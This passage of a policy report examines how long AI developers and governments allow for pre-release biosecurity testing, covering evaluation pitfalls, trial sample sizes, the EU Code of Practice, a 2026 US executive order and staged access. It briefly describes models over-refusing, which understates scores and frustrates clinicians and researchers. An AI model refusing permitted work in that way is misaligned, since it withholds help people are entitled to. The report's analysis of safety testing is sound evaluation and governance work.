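A bad result also leads to more work. After finding uplift in its radiological tests, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filter, and retested the model using the same framework. If a developer changes only a filter outside the model, earlier measurements of the model's abilities should still hold. Retraining can change those abilities, so the developer may have to repeat the quick tests and some of the expert grading. The schedule therefore needs time for a second round in case the first finds a problem.

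### What goes wrong in a rushed test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test is flawed, and evaluators often have to read through its attempts to find out which. While developing the robot task, Liu and colleagues noticed that agents kept looking for a manufacturer's instruction manual that human experts could read online but the agents' web tool could not retrieve. The team fixed this by adding a copy to the agents' files. An evaluator with only a day might have attributed those failures to a lack of biology skill.

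The team also rewrote the task instructions several times. Detailed hints helped earlier models, but later models did better with a simpler prompt, so reusing old instructions could make a new model look less capable than it is.

One model did better with a real robot than in the simulated version of the task. Its code at first contained small errors, such as the wrong name for a type of plate. A human assistant passed on the error messages but gave no other help. The model corrected each mistake on its next attempt, and all three experiments succeeded. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did worse in simulation because it did not always check its work there. If so, the simulated test missed an ability because it ended at the first submission, and a few more minutes would have revealed it.

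Refusals can distort a score even more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 58 per cent of its attempts at the DNA-fragment task but got full marks on the rest. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals and scored it at 100 per cent. Counting refusals as failures would have given it 42 per cent and badly understated its ability.

Studies with people add more opportunities for error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, advises researchers to test any custom interface rigorously before using it in a study. It also notes that people may do better with several models, which they can check against one another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which video and voice tools less refined than those in public products made existing problems worse. Even after pilot runs, Hong and colleagues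 had to relax the entry requirement for later tasks on the second day because so few participants met it.

A rushed test can also make a model look stronger than it is. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert, but the experts had to write code for jobs they would normally do with a design tool or by hand. The team thinks that this and the lack of feedback between tasks lowered the experts' scores. More time to prepare the human comparison might have narrowed the gap.

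For a release decision, errors that hide a model's ability are more dangerous than errors that exaggerate it. People usually look for a mistake when a score is surprisingly high, but a busy team may accept a low score without checking it.

### How many people a trial needs

If 5 per cent of beginners can complete a project with the internet alone, and a new model raises this to 10 per cent, a developer would want to know, but a small trial could easily miss the difference. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. They also usually set a significance level of 5 per cent, meaning that a trial of a model that gives no help would produce a false alarm one time in 20.

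With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The largest laboratory trial we found had 153 people in total.

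| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7.1% | 2,000 |

The success rate doubles in each of the first three rows, but detecting a doubling takes many more people when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected success rates close to those in the first row. The last row uses their later estimate that AI multiplies success by about 1.42. Confirming that effect on such a difficult project would take a trial of about 4,000 people.

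If Active Site tested two groups of 430, or 860 people, in the same laboratory 153 at a time, it would need six rounds and 48 weeks. Six laboratories could finish in eight weeks, but they would need six sets of staff and equipment, and differences between the sites might affect the results.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. If a study that size had two groups of 55, and 5 per cent of people succeeded without AI, it would reliably detect an effect only if AI raised the success rate to roughly 25 per cent.

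*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the number of people needed in each group from 430 to about 730. This makes sense in research, where a false result can mislead people for years, but before a release, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm. A developer that tests only for an increase, and accepts a false alarm one time in five, would need about 155 people per group for the same statistical power.

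*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects seeking statistical power in uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. This is good advice for a small pilot, and close observation can reveal where people get stuck. But developers' policies tie safeguards to thresholds, so someone eventually has to decide whether a model has crossed one. Describing what ten people did can't determine that if the expected success rate is one in 20.

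Recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, can provide more information from the same number of people. Researchers still have to judge whether reaching a later step brings someone meaningfully closer to finishing.

### Carrying results over from an older model

A developer that hopes to release a model within weeks of finishing it cannot run a large laboratory trial of it first. It has to rely on a trial of an earlier model and work out what the result implies for the new one.

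The models in a trial can change before it ends. In Active Site's trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 at the 28th of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th, so the result applies to a mixture of models. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using fixed, versioned copies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also tells researchers to fix the version. Fixing the version makes it clear which model a result applies to, but it means testing an older model.

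When the new model is ready, evaluators can also compare it with the fixed copy of the old one by giving both models the same quick tests, with the same tools and similar elicitation effort. If the scores are close, the trial's result probably applies to both. If the new model scores much higher, people may do much better with it than they did in the trial.

Worrying results from an older model are better evidence about its successors than reassuring ones. If the older model clearly helped beginners, a more capable successor probably would too, unless its safeguards stopped it, but a much better model might help even if the older one made no detectable difference. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

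The comparison can fail because the quick tests have become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks for every DNA-fragment attempt it didn't refuse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on the robot task. A successor could be far more useful in a laboratory without scoring higher on those tasks.

A small gain in a quick test can also mean a large gain on a long project. If a project has ten essential steps and a beginner with AI gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of attempts will succeed. Raising the success rate for each step to 98 per cent raises the overall rate to about 82 per cent. Esvelt and colleagues recommend scoring models on a continuous scale, because abilities can seem to appear suddenly when a test records only success or failure. Continuous scores would give more warning, but evaluators would still need to know how the steps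 combine.

Test results may also not apply to new ways of using a model. Active Site's participants typed questions to a chatbot and did the bench work themselves, so evaluators can learn little from the study about an agent that operates a robot or runs a specialised biology program for its user. Paskov and colleagues report that people's skill with AI and the tools available to a comparison group change over time, so the same model might help next year's beginners more or less than this year's.

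Testers have even less history to draw on for biological AI models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few small biosecurity studies mainly covered language models and were hard to use for predicting the risks of later models. None had measured how much a model trained on relevant biological data would add to the danger.

With one large laboratory trial, researchers have a single data point and cannot tell how steeply success rises with a model's score. Trials of several generations of models on the same tasks would show how well scores on quick tests predict what people can do with a model's help. The standard task libraries proposed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews would make such trials easier.

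A short study of the final model could fill part of the gap. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks from the trial's DNA assembly task, they found that only 29 of the 77 people with AI had reached the bench with a workable plan. Researchers could repeat just the planning stage, which needs only a computer, with new beginners. Half would use the 2025 models and half the new one. About 25 people in each half would be enough to detect a doubling in workable plans, and the study might take days instead of weeks. To predict how many would finish the task, the researchers would still have to assume that people with workable plans succeed at the bench as often as they did in 2025. If the new model is also better at explaining what went wrong at the bench, the prediction will be too low.

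## How much time have developers and governments allowed?

None of the rules described below sets a minimum number of days for biosecurity testing. The European Union comes closest, with a voluntary code that treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. A June 2026 US executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models, but it covers those models only because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Developers seldom publish how long they spend on testing. The known figures range from more than six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 to less than a week for some testers of o3, a later OpenAI model.

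### From half a year to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer before release. That period included further training and work on safeguards, so testing alone may have taken less time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the company's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

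Both accounts could be accurate. Automation can cut the time needed to run a question set to hours, but it speeds up expert red-teaming much less, and a discovery in the second month is most likely to come from red-teaming. The recollection about GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have needed two months to find the problem or may have started looking for it only in the seventh week.

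Different testers can get very different amounts of time with the same model. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work autonomously, had access to o3 for about three weeks before its release, while some sources told the Financial Times that testers had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially the same.

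Some developers report how many hours of work went into testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it cited 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners that included the American and British government institutes for AI testing. That could be 25 people working full time for five weeks or 125 people for one week, so the total gives some idea of the effort but little idea of how long anyone had to think, try again or wait for a result. After testing OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the two institutes described their time as limited but did not say how many days they had.

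To work out a testing period, an outsider would need to know when each group of testers received the model, which version it was and when the group reported back. System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, usually describe the tests in detail but leave out these dates. If testers receive a model on 1 March and report on 12 March, and the developer releases it on 20 March, the testers had 11 days and the developer had another eight to act on their findings. Counting back from the release would give 19 days.

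### The EU's 20 business days

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the closest thing to an official standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the independent experts who drafted its safety and security chapter, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Under the chapter's Appendix 3.4, developers give their evaluation teams enough time for the risk and the method, taking into account how new the method is. The drafters give the example of at least 20 business days, which they call "appropriate for most systemic risks" and test methods.

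Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Developers must always examine four of them, one of which is the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The chapter's description of this risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which is close to what a diffusion interval measures. The description also includes making an attack more damaging, so it applies even to a model that helps only experts.

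According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act obliges every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't make clear what that means in practice. The Code is a voluntary way to comply, and regulators will presume that a developer who follows it is obeying the Act. A developer who doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way, and the 20-day figure is then at most a hint of what regulators might expect.

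According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them from 2 August 2026.

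The 20 days have to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing their faults, running them and analysing the results. A team that spends eight days adapting and debugging the tests and four on analysis has eight left to run them. The wording doesn't specify when the period begins or how much of it the team must spend with the final version of the model. A developer could reasonably use half of it on an earlier version, since much of the preparation doesn't depend on the final version.

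"Most" allows for some tests that need less time and some that need more. Twenty business days would be more than enough for an existing question set. Active Site's laboratory trial had 39 sessions, one each weekday, so the laboratory work alone took almost twice as long, not counting the analysis.

Samwald and colleagues say that, besides time, evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Two weeks of testing with these resources could be more useful than four weeks without them.

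Some of the chapter's other provisions could save time later. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points during training, and these tests don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. They also estimate when they will have a model that crosses their next risk threshold. That estimate would let a developer start recruiting for a slow study months before it needed the results, although the chapter doesn't require this use.

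If the tests find an unacceptable risk, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The chapter doesn't give a separate number of days for either step. Developers may reuse any parts of the first assessment that still apply, so the second could be much shorter.

### Who sees the results, and when

By the time a developer places a model on the EU market, it has to give its report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The office therefore has no set period to review the results before release.

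For example, suppose a developer tests a model for 20 business days, from 1 to 26 February 2027, and launches it on Monday 1 March. It would have to approve its general safety framework by 15 February. On launch day it could send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and the detailed test results could follow as late as 22 March. By then the public would have been using the model for three weeks. If the model were open-weight, the office's comments would come too late to affect copies that people had already downloaded.

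The chapter contains several other deadlines that are easy to confuse with the testing period.

| Period | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 20 business days | An example of enough time for an evaluation team |
| 20 business days | An example of how long to advertise for outside evaluators |
| Two weeks before release | Latest date to approve the general safety framework |
| 15 business days after release | Longest delay for the full report on a model |
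| 30 business days | Longest a developer can normally hold up publication by outside evaluators who test a released model |
| Six months | Longest gap between reports on a developer's most capable models |

Outside evaluators should have adequate time before release, and the 20-day example applies to them too. A developer can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards.

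The report to the AI Office describes the resources that the developer gave its evaluators, so the office may learn how long they had. The public may not learn this, because developers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for offering so little transparency. Over the next few years, the EU could therefore collect a good record of testing periods that outside researchers cannot use.

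### Borrowing an older model's result

Developers can skip some of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, called a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full assessment. The developer must also know enough about its design and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

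The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way it could cause the harm. Second, its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. This resembles the comparison with a fixed older model that lets evaluators carry over a trial's result.

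Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could count as similarly safe for biology and still need full outside testing for cybersecurity. The exemption removes the need for outside evaluators before and after release. It doesn't expressly cancel the developer's own tests, but a separate provision lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A modest update could therefore be released after a few days of benchmarks.

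That is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, since testing every such release for four weeks would take up the time of scarce experts. It works less well when the benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the two models.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last, the developer dismisses two points as minor, and each model becomes the reference for the next. The fifth successor will score ten points above the original, although the developer never decided that a ten-point rise was minor. Samwald and colleagues ask for a wide safety margin in these comparisons, which should help. A developer could avoid the problem entirely by always comparing new models with the last one that outsiders fully tested.

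A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident reveals a risk nobody had noticed. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is longer than some estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

### What the industry objected to

Most of the industry's public complaints concern outside testing and the general burden of the Code. The position paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, listed in the German parliament's lobbying register, comes closest to addressing time. It objects to giving outside evaluators "sufficient time", engineering help, computing budgets and unrestricted access on request. It argues that developers at the time gave access only to selected assessors, under strict guidelines and confidentiality rules, and that the draft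 went far beyond this practice. It recommends relying more on work after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws.

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, and the final chapter partly addresses it. Evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The argument from existing practice is weaker, because the Code was meant to improve on that practice. Work after release is a useful addition for a hosted model, but it can't replace tests before release for an open-weight one.

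The paper also opposed a draft requirement to devote a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, because it argued that this would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The same objection could apply to a fixed number of days. If software someday does in two days what now takes a team four weeks, a rigid rule would make the team wait unnecessarily. The drafters allowed for faster testing by presenting 20 days as an example and tying it to the method, but this makes the standard harder to enforce.

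Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained about "burdensome external risk assessments" in a March 2025 draft of the Code. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said that the final version, published in July, still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. The complaint has some basis in the AI Act, whose preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", while the Code makes outside evaluation the norm.

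Google signed the EU AI Code of Practice despite its doubts. Kroet (2025) quotes Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, who worried about "steps that slow approvals" among other things. The code's safety chapter doesn't require a regulator's approval before release, so any delay it causes comes from the developer's own assessment. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that prompt deployment matters because AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034. That estimate is for AI as a whole and doesn't measure the cost of holding back one model for four weeks while customers keep using the previous one, which is the cost a developer would have to weigh against the benefit of testing.

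### Thirty days for the US government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers have the federal government examine certain models early. The whole order concerns cybersecurity. Officials develop secret benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in that field to count as "covered frontier models", so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

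The developer can then provide access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is therefore the maximum, and a developer that offered three days, or none, would break no rule. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

The 30 days end when a small group gets access, so news reports, which often describe this as a 30-day review before release, are right only if "release" includes that access. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 May, opens it to selected banks and hospitals on 31 May, and releases it to everyone on 1 August. The 30 days end on 31 May, two months before the public gets the model. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else does.

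An earlier draft was more ambitious, allowing up to 90 days of access before a planned release, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked certain aspects. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone chose 30 or 90 days by measuring how long the tests take.

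Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for designing the voluntary scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. Other agencies can take part where appropriate, but the White House doesn't name any health agency.

Under the scheme, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same tools. This could be a model for biosecurity. The order doesn't provide for a biological version, but one might give early access to companies that screen DNA orders and to public-health laboratories.

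The American period of 30 days and the European period of 20 business days, normally four weeks, are almost the same length but apply to different things.

| | EU Code | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 business days, as an example | Up to 30 days |
| Who uses the time | The developer's testers and outside evaluators | The federal government |
| Subject | Systemic risks, including biological ones | Cybersecurity |
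| What ends it | No fixed end, but the assessment must precede market release | Planned release to trusted partners |
| If the developer declines | It must show that it obeys the AI Act in another way | Nothing |

### State laws

The two best-known American state laws on the most advanced models don't set a testing period either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law's deadlines apply after something goes wrong, and developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours.

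A developer could comply with either law after a week of testing or after six months. The laws may still affect the length of testing indirectly, because a company can get into trouble if it releases a model without doing a study it promised in its published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little.

### Letting a few people in first

A developer can gain time by releasing a model to a small group first. Samwald and colleagues list this as an example of a safety measure, along with initially withholding the downloadable weights.

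In spring 2026, Anthropic similarly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses. It did this because the model was skilled at hacking. The decision is a useful precedent for biosecurity, but it is not evidence of how long a biological embargo should last, because many software flaws can be fixed faster than biological vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme applies restricted access to biology, for people who work on defending against biological threats.

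Vetted users will find some problems that testers missed, because they use the model for real tasks and have more varied experience. But they are chosen for being trustworthy and skilled, so a developer will learn little from them about what beginners or attackers would do. For example, if a thousand vaccine researchers use a model for three months without incident, that is weak evidence that it is safe to release to the public, because those researchers were unlikely to misuse it anyway.

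Staged access also makes it harder to tell when testing "before release" ends. Under the AI Act, a model is on the market once a developer first supplies it in the EU for commercial use, even free of charge. Giving a few European companies early access could therefore start the developer's legal duties months before the public launch. Under the American order, the same step ends the government's 30 days. Two developers' testing periods are comparable only if both are measured to the same stage of release.

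### Models below the thresholds

Most biological AI models fall outside all these arrangements. A common estimate of the computation used in training multiplies a model's parameters by the amount of data and then by six. For the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion base pairs, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. A genome model might not count as general-purpose in any case, and it has no cyber skills that would interest the National Security Agency. An academic group could finish training such a model on a Monday and publish its weights on the Tuesday without departing from the Code or the order.

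Some developers take precautions anyway. Those of Evo 2 and ESM3 left viral data out of training. Excluding data adds little to the time between training and release, so the length of testing is a poor measure of how careful they were. Epoch AI found that few biological models have safeguards, but no comparable survey records how long developers tested their models.

The EU's rules may apply to some of these tools indirectly. Under the Code, developers test a large language model with the tools they plan to connect it to, and with integrations they know people already use with similar models. If a company intends its chatbot to run a genome model, its evaluators should test the two together. That would cover cases where a capable agent lets beginners use a specialist tool, provided the company planned the connection. If someone else connects them after release, the developer may have to update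 its assessment, but only after people have started using the combination.

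## How long should testing take?

No published study seems to derive a testing period from how fast techniques spread in the past. Some people propose a fixed number of days. Others propose testing until testers and defenders have finished specified work, testing only the riskiest models, or giving users access in stages. A simple calculation can connect these proposals to the historical record. With one set of invented inputs, it gives a testing period of about nine weeks, but fairly modest changes to those inputs give anything from no testing to about 14 weeks.

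### A fixed number of days

A fixed testing period is easy to plan for. Outside testers can book staff, customers know roughly when to expect the model, and a manager under pressure to launch can't cut testing short. The length tends to come from bargaining. According to SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, the US government originally wanted 90 days to review new models and companies reportedly wanted 14. The June 2026 order allows up to 30.

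Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the company Hadrian, told SC Media that 30 days is enough because the risks, including bioweapons, belong to known categories. He said the evaluations are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. He is probably right about tests that are ready to run. But a laboratory trial has to wait for cells to grow, even when the risk is familiar, and Active Site's trial needed eight weeks of sessions. John Watters, chief executive of iCOUNTER, called 30 days a reasonable starting point and thought the bigger question was what the government wanted to learn in that time.

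Outsiders can't answer Watters's question yet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finished its testing framework but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", but outsiders can't check this. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) said the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

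*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but calls for published thresholds, time limits and outcomes that outsiders can understand. Export controls are a precedent. For decades, governments published the technical limits that brought a product under the rules, such as the bit length of its encryption, but kept their assessment methods secret.

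A deadline also doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. Under a 30-day rule with no other requirements, a company could receive alarming results on day 29 and still release the model on day 31. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and contrasts AI with medicines, which companies have to put through clinical trials under a regulator's framework.

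But the lack of an agreed procedure has also caused problems. After Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, officials worried that people could bypass its safeguards. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and that the company withdrew it worldwide. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. A month of agreed testing might not have settled the dispute, but it would have given both sides more time.

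### Conditions instead of a date

Trump and colleagues would end testing when developers meet set conditions for release, called exit criteria, rather than after a fixed time. They consider 30 days useful for software but call it "a poor proxy for biological readiness" because they expect biological assessment to take weeks or months.

Under their proposal, an embargo begins with a written account of what caused concern, what evidence would justify release, which groups will evaluate the model and who has the authority to decide. The cause should be an ability testers have demonstrated, such as making a sensitive task easier for less skilled people. An embargo based on a brand name or a family of models would be too broad, because it would also restrict versions that lack the ability. The embargo ends after an observable event, such as an auditor finishing an audit or screening companies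 updating their software.

This suits biology because the amount of work needed varies so much. A model that raises no new concern could be released within days, while one that helps beginners with a task they used to fail might need a new trial. A company also gains nothing by stalling until a deadline passes.

The criteria have to be demanding, but some that Trump and colleagues suggest are not. Their examples include an audit plan and a documented decision that release can proceed, and a developer could write either in an afternoon. Other criteria could delay release too long because they depend on people the developer doesn't control. If release has to wait for a new screening standard, a slow committee could hold up a useful model for a year, and a rival with a seat on the committee might prolong the delay deliberately. Trump and colleagues would guard against abuse with conflict-of-interest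 rules, independent audits and public reports of what evaluators tested and what changed as a result, but they don't propose a latest date for release.

A testing policy can combine dates with conditions. A developer might promise at least four weeks of testing, to prevent a rushed sign-off, and then release the model as soon as it meets the criteria. If it still hasn't met them by week 16, an independent body would have to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or keep testing.

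Developers could make exit criteria more credible by deciding how they will respond to a bad result before anyone has seen one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a specific response. It also recommends a standard format for uplift results, because developers currently use different methods, baselines and ways of reporting. An exit criterion such as "no more uplift than the previous model" is hard to enforce if each company measures uplift differently.

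### Long tests for a few models

Another option is to reserve long tests for the models most likely to be dangerous. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, August 2024) proposed mandatory tests before release for two narrow classes of biological model. The first is models trained with very large amounts of computing power (for example, more than 10²⁶ operations) and biological data. The second is models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain.

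A federal agency would have an independent team evaluate these models and could impose safety measures if necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues think voluntary testing won't be enough because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and no standard method exists. They point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary ethics alone to protect people in experiments.

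They don't specify how many days testing should take. They ask for a "speedy review" with adequate funding, and expect automated, standardised tests to help. Officials would set thresholds in advance and presume at the start that the model should be open. If a direct test would be dangerous, evaluators could use a harmless substitute, as Active Site did in its trial.

A law in the United States could have covered much of the field in 2024. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58 per cent of 59 publications on biological models had at least one American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. The share may have changed since then, and a rule in one country gives developers a reason to release their models from another. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to harmonise their standards but wouldn't delay effective tests until governments agree.

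Deciding which models a rule should cover is harder. Evo 2 was trained with roughly a fiftieth of the suggested computing threshold, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so it would probably fall outside both classes. Bloomfield and colleagues would let regulators change the definition as the technology changes. They also warn that further training of a published model is often much cheaper than training a new one, so a rule has to account for what others could add later. An evaluator who tests only the developer's version could finish in a week and miss capabilities that further training would add.

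### Opening access by stages

Staged access gives each group of users its own waiting time. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users for riskier tools. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello aim to balance security against fair access for legitimate researchers.

The checks needn't take long. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on research institutions, which already vet people through hiring, training and reviews of safety and ethics. A company hosting a model could then rely on that vetting instead of guessing from someone's questions whether they were honest. SecureBio would go further, with a national standard that denies unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default.

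The early stages of a release need tests too. GovAI finds that evaluations have concentrated on the public version of a model and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. If vetted scientists receive a version that refuses fewer questions, testing the public version reveals little about what would happen if one of them misused theirs or had a password stolen.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report, which concludes that limits on access may stop individuals with few resources but not states or other well-resourced groups. RAND therefore recommends detection as well, including ways for companies to combine warning signs that are ambiguous on their own. Detection is possible only while a developer hosts the model, which is another reason to test a model longest if its weights will be published.

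### What delay costs medicine and open science

Better biological models could help people who are ill now. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, better design of mRNA medicines and improved cell therapies among the benefits. It adds that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. If AI can reverse even part of that decline, delaying a model's release for testing would make patients wait longer for new treatments.

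A few weeks of testing are a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug, because a promising molecule still has to go through animal tests and clinical trials, as the Belfer Center acknowledges. But if work on a drug can't start without the new model, releasing the model nine weeks later delays the drug by nine weeks, and some patients can't wait. To reduce this delay, drug researchers can have early access while testing continues for everyone else. Until then, they still have the previous model. During an outbreak, the difference between the two models might matter a great deal, so a sensible rule would let health agencies ask for emergency access.

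Releasing a model too early can also harm medicine. A developer that doesn't know which questions are dangerous may make its model refuse anything that sounds risky. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that this approach could affect clinicians, frustrate students and teachers, and hinder beneficial research. Two more weeks of training a filter to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones might prevent a year of needless refusals.

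Delaying or restricting a model's release can also hinder open science. Researchers publish their models so that others can check, adapt and build on them, and Bloomfield and colleagues list public health benefits among the results. To limit the harm to open science, they propose exempting most models and restricting the rest only when tests find a serious problem.

Selective access can also create a privileged group. Trump and colleagues warn that an embargo limited to a few firms and national partners would start to look like a scientific hierarchy. It would also leave out experts in hospitals, public-health laboratories and universities. Doc McConnell of Finite State made a similar complaint about the American order, telling SC Media that secret tests and early-access schemes keep new models from cybersecurity workers who could use them today.

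NTI answers that developers should judge users by transparent criteria, apply them consistently and make the approved route easy to use. *Know Your Scientist* adds that most biological design tools have little practical effect without laboratory work, which usually requires an institution anyway. These replies should satisfy a university researcher, but they don't help an independent programmer who wants to improve a model or a student at a college that no one has considered for approval. A time limit would help them more. This is one advantage of the bargain Trump and colleagues propose, in which the developer gets temporary secrecy and then publicly reports how it used the time.

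### From past waits to a number of weeks

The calculation below is original to this report. It uses invented inputs to show how the quantities fit together, so its result is not a recommendation for any real model.

Let T be the number of weeks of testing. Let L be the harm avoided if testers find a hazard, measured in units of one week's delay cost. L = 40 therefore means that finding the hazard is worth 40 weeks of delay. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the average number of weeks that testers need to find it. If they are equally likely to find it in any week they haven't already done so, then:

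chance of finding the hazard = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

net benefit of testing = L × (1 − e^(−T/τ)) − T

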